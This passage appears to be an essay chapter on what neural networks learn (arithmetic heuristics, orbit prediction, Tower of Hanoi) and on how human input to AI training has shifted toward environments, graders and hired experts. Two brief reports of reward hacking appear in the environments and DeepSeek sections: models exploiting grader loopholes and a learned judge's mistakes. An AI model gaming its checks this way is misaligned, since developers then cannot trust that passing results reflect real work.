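Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic when they have to answer without written steps. They give their conclusion in the title, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics*. A small share of the neurons did most of the computation. Each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result in a certain range or a number ending in a certain digit, and made the answers that fit its pattern more probable. Together, many such neurons can single out the right answer even though none could alone, much like the two rough rules that leave 158 for 226 − 68.

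The researchers tested this by switching neurons off. Accuracy on a sum fell more when they switched off neurons whose patterns matched that sum than when they switched off the same number of other neurons. They also followed one model through training and found that it relied on such rules from early on and that a better algorithm did not later replace them.

This partly supports Chollet, who argued that language models add without having learned to carry digits, though the models did not simply look up stored sums either. The finding of a bag of heuristics is harder to reconcile with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding of trigonometry, since the two teams examined some of the same models. But the two descriptions overlap to some extent. A neuron that responds to the last digit of a number is in effect reading a dial with ten positions, and a neuron that responds to a range supplies the rough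 size. With enough of these neurons, whether the whole counts as an algorithm depends partly on how the word is defined.

A bag of rules works best on numbers like those in the training data, and it may give a wrong answer with no sign of error. Frontier models can avoid this problem by writing out the steps or running a program, so evidence about instant answers in models of up to 70 billion parameters is a poor guide to how accurately current products calculate. It is better evidence of what networks learn from next-token training when nothing forces them to be exact.

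### Orbits without a law of gravitation

Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses in the early 17th century, which made it possible to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two bodies:

force = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Newton's law also covers cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

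Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the Newtonian mechanics that explains them. They simulated 10 million sequences of up to ten planets orbiting a sun, and turned positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for over 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

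The researchers then fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it a little further, to predict forces. They gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the positions of the planets in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which leaves out the distance and one of the masses. The program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, so the examples contained enough information to recover the law.

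Something similar happened with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but in ways that left the same moves legal. Apparently it had kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move. Training on the game records still helped with other tasks. A transformer trained on them could tell which player had more pieces 95.6 per cent of the time, against 75.4 per cent for one without that training.

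The orbit model had seen only coordinates, but language models have read physics textbooks, so Vafa and colleagues ran a small test with OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, and the model had to predict the missing values. Most of the predictions were poor, and no model's predictions led to Newton's law. The test covered only five solar systems, and the researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces. The results suggest that the models did not recognise that Newton's law applied, though they could certainly recite it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

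### Which training choices change the result

Several groups have since asked what went wrong. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame three choices in how Vafa and colleagues trained their network. The first was to divide coordinates into 7,000 intervals and treat each interval as a token. Each token started with an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn from data which intervals lie next to each other. It learned this badly, and without knowing how far apart two points are, it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance. When Liu and colleagues examined the published model, they found that it represented a circle in space as four blurry clouds.

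They therefore gave a new network plain numbers. Its small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training mostly fixed this, because the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

Finally, they limited how many past positions the network could use. With 100 positions, it learned something like Kepler's law rather than Newton's. The researchers could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from the network's internal numbers, but the force only roughly. With just two positions, they could read the shape only roughly, but a simple linear readout accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the force.

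Liu and colleagues used simpler data than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. More importantly, they limited the network's history to two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations give the next position from the last two. Networks with longer histories predicted orbits better, and Kepler's method gives a lower loss here than Newton's, so they would not have chosen two positions based on prediction accuracy alone. The result shows that a transformer can learn Newtonian forces, but people used their knowledge of the answer to set up the training.

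In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) think the network had learned more physics than the test revealed. Fine-tuning changes the network being tested, so they kept its parameters fixed and trained only a linear readout of its internal numbers. On 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, this readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the network had lost some of its information about speed and distance. A linear readout of the raw inputs reached only 0.45, so the network must have computed some of the information that the first readout used.

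They also showed that fine-tuning can err in the other direction. In networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova, the readout correctly found almost no trace of the energy they were looking for. After fine-tuning, the networks seemed to do fairly well, but only because fine-tuning had taught them the answer.

Their criticism weakens the original result without overturning it. The readout was off by about 25 per cent on average, and the formula recovered from it contained the 1/r² of Newton's law plus terms that do not belong there. The critics suggest that the fine-tuning data were too narrow because every star had the same mass. That may explain the failure on our solar system, but not the five strange formulas, which came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with stars of different masses. Vafa and colleagues had also anticipated the objection. A readout can show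 that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. A network that contains the force but does not use it when learning a new task from a few examples is of limited use in physics.

Others have tried adding a second objective to next-token prediction. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that predicting tokens does not specifically train a transformer to compress the past into a description of the current situation. They train it to predict its own next internal state as well, and report better results in planning and reasoning. Their method requires no knowledge of the subject, so it could in principle work where nobody knows the underlying law.

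Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, added physics to the training of an orbit model. In one version, the network also had to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the average squared error of its predicted positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14, and every run improved. Forces remained difficult to predict. The best version raised the agreement between predicted and true force directions from 0.34 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect, but the researchers measured this on only one training run.

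Freeborn calls this mixed picture the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". He thinks that deep learning systems often capture real patterns in their subject, but as many pieces that each work locally rather than a few principles that apply everywhere. They also tend to describe the subject in different variables from the ones scientists use. The orbit model fits this description well. The network that learned clock arithmetic does not, since it found one compact rule, but it only had to learn one operation on 113 numbers. That task strongly favoured a compact rule, whereas a network that could predict orbits by ellipses had little pressure to find forces.

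### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Reasoning models write out many steps before answering, so they could carry out an algorithm in writing. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested several such models on puzzles of adjustable size in *The Illusion of Thinking*. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.

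On small puzzles, ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both failed completely on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy fell to zero by about ten disks. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles got harder, although they had not reached their length limit. Even giving them the solution method in the instructions helped little. Gary Marcus and other critics of deep learning saw this as strong evidence that the models imitate reasoning rather than carry out algorithms.

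Within days, Alex Lawsen, who listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as his co-author, objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under certain restrictions, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's team had counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space for listing moves, and that they did well when he asked for a program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi. He later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the point about unsolvable puzzles was correct. The program is weaker evidence, because many programming textbooks include solutions to the Tower of Hanoi.

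A sudden collapse also need not mean that a model has no algorithm. A model that follows the right method and gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would solve 88 per cent of puzzles with seven disks, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve, even though its method stayed the same. People who work through a thousand moves without checking make mistakes too. But accumulated errors do not explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

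In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the experiments and showed that both sides were partly right. When they used only solvable river crossings, the model handled cases with more than 100 pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time so that the model had enough space to answer, but it still had trouble at around eight disks.

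In Apple's own tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. Apple's team suspected that the model had seen few examples of the larger river crossings in training. The gap between the two puzzles is more telling than the collapse, because a model working from the rules alone should not have done so much worse on the shorter one.

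Later systems have gone far beyond ten disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They asked a small, cheap language model for one move at a time and took repeated votes on each move. A language model can therefore complete a very long chain of steps if something catches its errors. But people had divided up the task and supplied the rule for choosing each move, so the model only had to apply it. GPT-6 Astra came closer to finding a method by itself when it wrote programs for the maze game in ARC-AGI-3.

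## How much human intervention training needs

The orbit network that learned Newtonian forces and the system that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi both depended on human preparation. Optimists about AGI say training needs less and less of this kind of help. Engineers have removed several kinds of help since 2012, but often by relying more on another kind.

### Seven kinds of help

The table sorts human intervention into kinds, with a program that learns chess as the example.

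| Kind of intervention | What people might supply for chess |
|---|---|
| Hand-made features | Quantities worth computing from the board, such as how exposed the king is |
| Worked examples and labels | Games by strong players, or positions marked as good or bad |
| Rules of the task | How each piece moves |
| Reward or checker | One point for a win, none for a loss |
| Training environment | Software that carries out each move and returns the new position |
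| Choice of data | Which players' games to include |
| Network design and learning algorithm | The layers, the loss and the way the parameters change |

The kinds overlap a little, since software that carries out chess moves must contain the rules.

It also matters whether people are counting the effort for each task or the effort altogether:

total effort = shared effort + number of tasks × effort per task

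A company that spends 100 hours of human work on each of ten tasks spends 1,000 hours, not counting work that serves every task, such as designing the network. If a better method needs only one hour per task and the company then trains on 10,000 tasks, it spends 10,000 hours. Training then needs a hundredth as much human input per task but uses ten times as much in total, so it can be true both that human input has fallen and that it has risen.

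### Image features

Until about 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs worked in two stages. Engineers wrote code that turned each picture into features they thought useful, such as how many edges ran in each direction in each part of the image. A fairly simple algorithm then learned which features went with which label. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton learned its own features from the pixels. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

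People still had to label the training data. The network trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and ImageNet's makers had paid tens of thousands of online workers to sort the pictures. The designers also built in some knowledge of images. Their network applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, and they added mirrored copies to the training data because mirroring a picture doesn't change what it shows. But engineers could now train the same kind of network on X-rays or road signs by collecting new labels, without designing features for either.

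### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game programs show most clearly what engineers removed, because each did without something its predecessor had used. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the series began with Go because no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn from data. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. Its input still included hand-made features, such as the number of empty points next to a group of stones. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one.

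AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random moves and used no human games. Its only input was the positions of the stones over the last few moves and whose turn it was. Before each move, a search program tried possible continuations, guided by the network, and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choice and the eventual winner, which improved the next search. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none.

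People still supplied the rules, which the search needed to work out where a move would lead. They also used the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go board leaves the position equivalent. AlphaZero, later in 2017, did not use this symmetry. It learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one design, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading program with extensive hand-coded chess knowledge, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million. Some chess experts thought the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish. In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

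MuZero searches without using the game's rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it turns a position into internal numbers, learns to predict how each move will change them, and plans with these predictions. MuZero remained superhuman at the three board games and set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games, which AlphaZero could not have played without a program that encoded their rules.

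But the game software still contained the rules, and it gave MuZero the legal moves in the current position and the result of the game. MuZero could learn how chess works because it could play millions of games in software that enforced the rules. Such software already exists for chess and Atari games, where the score is exact, but for bookkeeping somebody has to build it and decide what counts as a good result.

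### From labelled text to plain text

Language programs used to need a labelled data set for each task, such as pairs of translated sentences or reviews marked as favourable or unfavourable, but text prediction needs no labels. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, trained on about 8 million web pages and beat the previous best results on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction, without training on those tests' data. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could attempt many tasks by in-context learning, and it added two-digit numbers almost perfectly when its prompt included worked examples.

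People still chose the text. For GPT-2, OpenAI used pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three net votes. For GPT-3, it trained a filter to keep web pages that resembled text it already trusted. Labelling effort per task had almost disappeared, but the human work behind the data was far greater than for any labelled collection. OpenAI did not have to commission that work, because people had already written nearly all of the text for other purposes.

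OpenAI returned to human labels to train its models to follow instructions. For InstructGPT, in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the network's outputs. A second network learned to predict these rankings and supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, so for this purpose a modest amount of well-chosen human input helped more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

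### Reasoning without worked solutions

Developers also used to teach models to reason by having people write out solutions step by step. The Chinese company DeepSeek tested whether a model could learn to reason without these solutions, and reported the results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network of 671 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone to produce a model called R1-Zero.

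For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer one reward for a correct result and another for keeping the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The training method then compared the answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training made answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. Counting only the reward for correctness, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage rises to 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

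On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. (The paper's first version gave the average as 71.0 per cent, as does *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).) During training, the model began to write longer answers, check its steps and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples to teach it to do this.

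DeepSeek removed the worked solutions but kept the questions and the means of checking answers. It lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems for this kind of training. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. For competition programming problems whose official tests were not public, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote new tests, and DeepSeek filtered them using programs people had already submitted.

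Trial and error seems to work best when the network has already learned a lot, as the base model had. It had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code, and already solved about one AIME problem in six. Its training text even included web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. DeepSeek says that this enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out good ones. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a comparison that supports this explanation. A smaller model of 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning, reached 47.0 per cent on the AIME, while a model of the same size that instead imitated the stronger model's solutions reached 72.6 per cent.

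R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, and its answers were hard to read. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek therefore had human annotators rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style. A language model produced more examples in that style, and people checked them. DeepSeek later added about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of other tasks. To train a model to rate how helpful answers were, it used 66,000 comparisons made by its own language model instead of by people.

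The extra work hardly changed R1's mathematics score, which ended at 79.8 per cent on the AIME. On AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6 per cent. Training therefore needed few examples where a program could check the answer, but it did need them for style and helpfulness. DeepSeek found that long training against a learned judge led the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, so it limited that part to a few hundred steps.

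### Tasks that the model sets itself

R1-Zero still depended on questions that people had collected. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent its own questions. Each question involves a short program, an input and its output, with one of the three missing. Given the program "double the number and add one" and the input 4, the model has to work out the output, 9. Given the program and the output 9, it has to find an input that produces 9. Given only inputs and outputs, it has to write the program.

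The same network proposes the tasks and solves them, and Python, an ordinary programming language, runs the code to check both. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in several attempts:

reward for a valid task = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds

A task earns 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. This steers the proposer towards tasks that are hard but not impossible for the model at its current level.

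Two 7-billion-parameter versions of the system practised only on code, yet their average scores on mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. On mathematics and programming combined, the system scored on average 1.8 points higher than earlier models that also trained without worked solutions but used tens of thousands of problems selected by humans. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

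The paper's phrase "zero data" applies only to this last stage. The networks had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three kinds of task, wrote the reward formulas, and used Python, which people had built long before, for exact checking. The experiment showed that people don't have to collect questions in a field where a computer can check any question the model invents, but it did not show how a model could set itself exercises in diplomacy or nursing.

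### A learning rule found by machine

Researchers also supply the learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, they decide what a network should predict and how a reward should change its parameters. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, noted that people had found the existing rules by hand over years of research, and tried to automate the search. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, produced a rule that outperformed the hand-designed ones on a standard test.

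The researchers used two levels of learning. Many game-playing networks trained on 57 Atari games. A second network took in their actions, predictions and rewards, and produced targets for updating each player. Gradient descent adjusted this second network so that players trained on its targets obtained more reward. The researchers then froze it and used it as the learning rule for new players. They had left the meaning of some of the players' predictions open, and some of these turned out to signal large upcoming rewards or how varied the player's later actions would be.

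*Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, gives the rule's Atari score as 13.86. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. The rule also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which were not used to discover it. A second rule, discovered with a more varied set of 103 environments, did better.

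The discovery replaced one piece of human design. People still chose the games, designed both networks and wrote the procedure that trained the second one. In the formula above, the discovery reduces shared effort, because one rule can serve many tasks. But it increases the demand for environments, because the rule improved when it was learned from more kinds of game.

### Buying environments

Language models now train in software environments built for the purpose. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. One type is a copy of a holiday-rental website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Another is a copy of a spreadsheet program, where it has to make a table of revenue by region. Each task needs an instruction and a grader, which is usually a program or another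 language model with a list of criteria.

A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack may cost $300,000. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Tasks also have to be at the right level of difficulty, as R1-Zero's training method shows. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed at least 2 or 3 per cent of the time at first, and one suggested replacing a task once the model succeeded about 70 per cent of the time. Companies therefore need new and harder tasks as models improve.

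Graders cause the most trouble. In a programming task, for example, a model may find the correct fix in a later version of the code instead of working it out. Builders need many attempts to close such loopholes. Barber and Denain's interviewees found experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them and check their work, including whether the experts had secretly used a language model.

Estimates of total spending differ widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At the usual price per task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks if none of it went on the environments themselves. But *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the venture capital firm Wing, put Anthropic's annual spending only in the tens of millions of dollars and projected three- to fivefold growth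 into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave it below $500 million. It is not clear whether Anthropic spent the amount it had discussed.

Investors expect the demand to last. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that builds copies of popular applications for training, reached a valuation of $750 million.

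### Hiring experts

More money goes to companies that recruit people to write problems, answers and grading criteria, and to judge what models produce. Mercor, founded in 2023, is the largest with recent figures available. Its contractors include doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers with doctorates. In July 2026 its revenue was running at $2 billion a year, double the rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Contractors received 60 to 70 per cent of what it billed. Mercor had about 400 full-time employees but paid contractors more than $4 million a day, enough to pay 8,000 people $500 each.

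An annual rate based on one good month can overstate revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, summarises a financial document obtained by The Information that shows actual revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products such as ChatGPT. Roughly two-thirds of the revenue, about $410 million, went to contractors.

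Mercor's competitors are growing too. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that Micro1's annual revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in eight months and that Handshake's had passed $1 billion. These figures include what the companies pay contractors, and some come from unnamed sources. Micro1 also pays hundreds of people to record how they handle everyday objects at home, as training data for robots.

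Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, thinks better models will need more human expertise. When the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, he wrote that "AI is only as useful as the human expertise behind it" (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). He sells that expertise, so his customers' willingness to pay for it is stronger evidence than his opinion. Mercor claims to have more than five million experts in its network, a figure repeated in TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*, but that is a poor guide to how many are working at any time. InstructGPT's figure of 40 contractors, by contrast, includes only people who did some of the work.

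Computing still costs far more than human input. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. If Wing's estimate is right, Anthropic spent roughly one per cent of that or less on environments, though this leaves out payments for other kinds of human data. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. So human input can grow quickly and still be a small part of the cost of training.

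### What fell, what moved and what grew

The table shows what people supplied for each system. A dash means that the kind of help does not apply.

| System | Features | Examples or labels | Rules | Reward or checker | Environment | Choice of data | Design and algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical image programs before 2012 | Yes | Image labels | – | – | – | Images | Yes |
| ImageNet network, 2012 | No | 1.2 million image labels | – | – | – | Images | Yes |
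| AlphaGo | Some | 30 million positions from human games | Yes | Win or loss | Go software | Human games | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes, with symmetries | Win or loss | Go software | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | Yes | Game result | Software for three games | No | Yes, one design for all three |
| MuZero | No | No | Only inside the environment | Result or score | Board and Atari games | No | Yes |
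| GPT-3 | No | A few in the input | – | – | – | Filtered text | Yes |
| R1-Zero | No | Final answers, no worked solutions | – | Answer checks and code tests | Software that runs code | Text and questions | Yes |
| Absolute Zero | No | None after pretraining | Three kinds of task | Reward formulas and Python | Python | Text for the base model | Yes |
| Discovered rule, 2025 | No | No | Only inside the environment | Game scores | 57 Atari games | Choice of games | Networks yes, learning rule no |
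| Leading language models, 2026 | No | Expert answers and ratings | Inside the environments | Tests, criteria and learned judges | Copies of applications, code projects | Text and tasks | Yes |

These systems use almost no hand-made features. They also use far fewer worked examples per task, most clearly in board games and in mathematics with checkable answers. Results improved as these inputs shrank. AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games, beat AlphaGo, and R1-Zero gained more than 60 percentage points on the AIME through training that used no worked solutions.

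Other kinds of human help are still present but enter training in different places. MuZero's search was not given the rules of the game, but the software it played in still contained them. Text that people wrote for other reasons now provides much of what models used to learn from labelled data sets. Models also do some of the judging that people used to do, as with DeepSeek's 66,000 comparisons, although those models learned from human text and ratings.

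Companies use more purpose-built environments, graders and expert-written problems than they used to, and spend more on them in total. This does not prove that each task needs more human work than before, because companies now train on far more tasks, and harder ones. They may also pay for expert help because it brings a faster return, even where a model could eventually manage without it. People still choose most of the data and design the networks, though the discovered learning rule is a partial exception.

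Human effort per task has fallen most where a quick and exact check already existed. In other fields, people first have to decide what a good result is and build a way to check for it. Mathematics was the easiest place to begin, but one founder told Barber and Denain that skill from mathematics tasks carries over less well to other abilities. The companies are now paying for separate simulations of office work involving expense reports, spreadsheets and customer records.

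## The argument that less intervention will soon give general learning

Many optimists see a direction in this history. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. Training has needed less and less human input made for a particular task.
2. Each reduction widened the range of things that one method can learn.
3. Developers can remove the remaining input in the same way.
4. They will do so soon.

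If all four premises are true, there will soon be a method that learns whatever people can learn, without anyone preparing it for the task. Hardly anyone states the whole argument in this form, but its parts come from three well-known texts.

### Where the premises come from

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, described a recurring pattern in AI research in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses much more computation overtakes it. In the 1970s, for example, statistical speech recognition programs outperformed ones that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thinks this keeps happening because computing keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning make the best use of the extra computation. He counts Deep Blue as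 a victory for search, although its engineers had hand-coded a great deal of chess knowledge.

His examples are good evidence that general methods tend to beat hand-built knowledge. But they all come from fields where people had already decided what the program should do and how to measure success, so they don't show that developers can do without those decisions too.

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander described learning algorithms that could at first learn only Go, then any board game, then video games, and then skills such as writing and art. He placed the field roughly at that stage in 2021, and expected later algorithms to learn any skill, then whole careers, and eventually to pursue long-term goals in the world.

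*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) is the best-known defence of the claim that the remaining human input can soon be removed too. Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, predict that AI systems will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions instead of from human data. They call this transition "imminent" and think that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a strong enough foundation. They think imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people know. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these ways of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same.

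The claim that human input is falling holds up well when input is measured per task, as the change from AlphaGo to AlphaZero showed, even though total spending on experts and environments has risen. But less input does not necessarily mean wider learning, because a system can train without any human examples and still learn only one game.

### How far AlphaZero's generality reached

AlphaZero used one design for chess, shogi and Go, and MuZero added Atari games, making both systems broader than AlphaGo. But all these tasks came with software that enforced the rules and kept score. Alexander pointed out that AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because rocket design is not a board game in which it can play against itself and see its mistakes.

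DeepMind has applied related methods beyond games. With AlphaTensor, researchers turned the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers into a single-player game. AlphaProof learned to prove theorems in a formal language that lets software check every step. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated some 100 million more. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though people had translated the contest problems into the formal language. The method therefore extends to problems that people can state exactly and whose solutions a computer can check.

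A physical simulator can supply some variety too. Alexander described a DeepMind experiment in which a program practised many games in a simulated three-dimensional world. It then found decent strategies at the first attempt for some games it had not been trained on, such as hide-and-seek. This is evidence that practice on varied tasks widens what a system can do, but people had built the world and defined its games.

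Silver and Sutton themselves write that agents of this type "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality. A simulation usually has one exact reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and involve many goals that are hard to define. Removing human games made AlphaZero stronger and somewhat broader, but the largest gain in breadth came from training language models on far more human material than any game program used. So removing human input does not always make a method more general.

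Silver and Sutton hope to keep the breadth of language models while regaining AlphaZero's ability to discover things for itself. Their plan depends on finding rewards for ordinary tasks.

### Why most work has no reward that a machine can check

In mathematics, a program can compare a final answer with the known one or check a formal proof line by line. In programming, it can run tests on the code. These checks take so little time and computing that a developer can repeat them millions of times. They also come close to measuring what people want, although code can pass its tests and still contain faults.

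Outside these fields, success is usually slower and harder to measure:

| Work | Possible reward | Typical wait | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Answer matches the known one | Seconds | Wrong reasoning can reach the right answer |
| Programming | Code passes its tests | Seconds or minutes | The tests may miss a fault |
| Teaching Spanish | The pupil's exam result | Months | Coaching for the exam may replace learning |
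| Health advice | Heart rate, sleep, activity | Weeks to years | These numbers can improve while health gets worse |
| Company strategy | Profit | Years | Luck may matter more than the advice |

Waiting for results makes learning by trial and error much harder. If each trial took a day and had to follow the one before, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games would have taken more than 13,000 years instead of three days. Running 10,000 trials at once would shorten this to about 16 months, but a system learning to teach would then need 10,000 pupils at a time.

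Chance also makes it hard to tell which business plans are better. Suppose a better plan raises the probability of success from 50 to 52 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a test would need about 10,000 attempts with each plan to be likely to detect the difference, and no company can try a plan that many times under the same conditions. In mathematics, one check of an answer is enough because the correct answer to a problem doesn't change.

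Mathematics and code therefore have an advantage only partly because developers started there. Some other fields could become checkable if people built accurate simulators. Rocket design may be one of them, since engineers already simulate parts of it. But someone has to establish that the simulator matches reality, and nobody knows how to write an accurate simulator for teaching or diplomacy.

### Attempts to train without exact checks

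One substitute is human judgement, which InstructGPT's training already used. Silver and Sutton think this limits performance, because the system can't discover a strategy that the judge doesn't appreciate. When AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, some professional commentators at first thought one of its best moves was a mistake. A system trained on their ratings would have learned to avoid that move.

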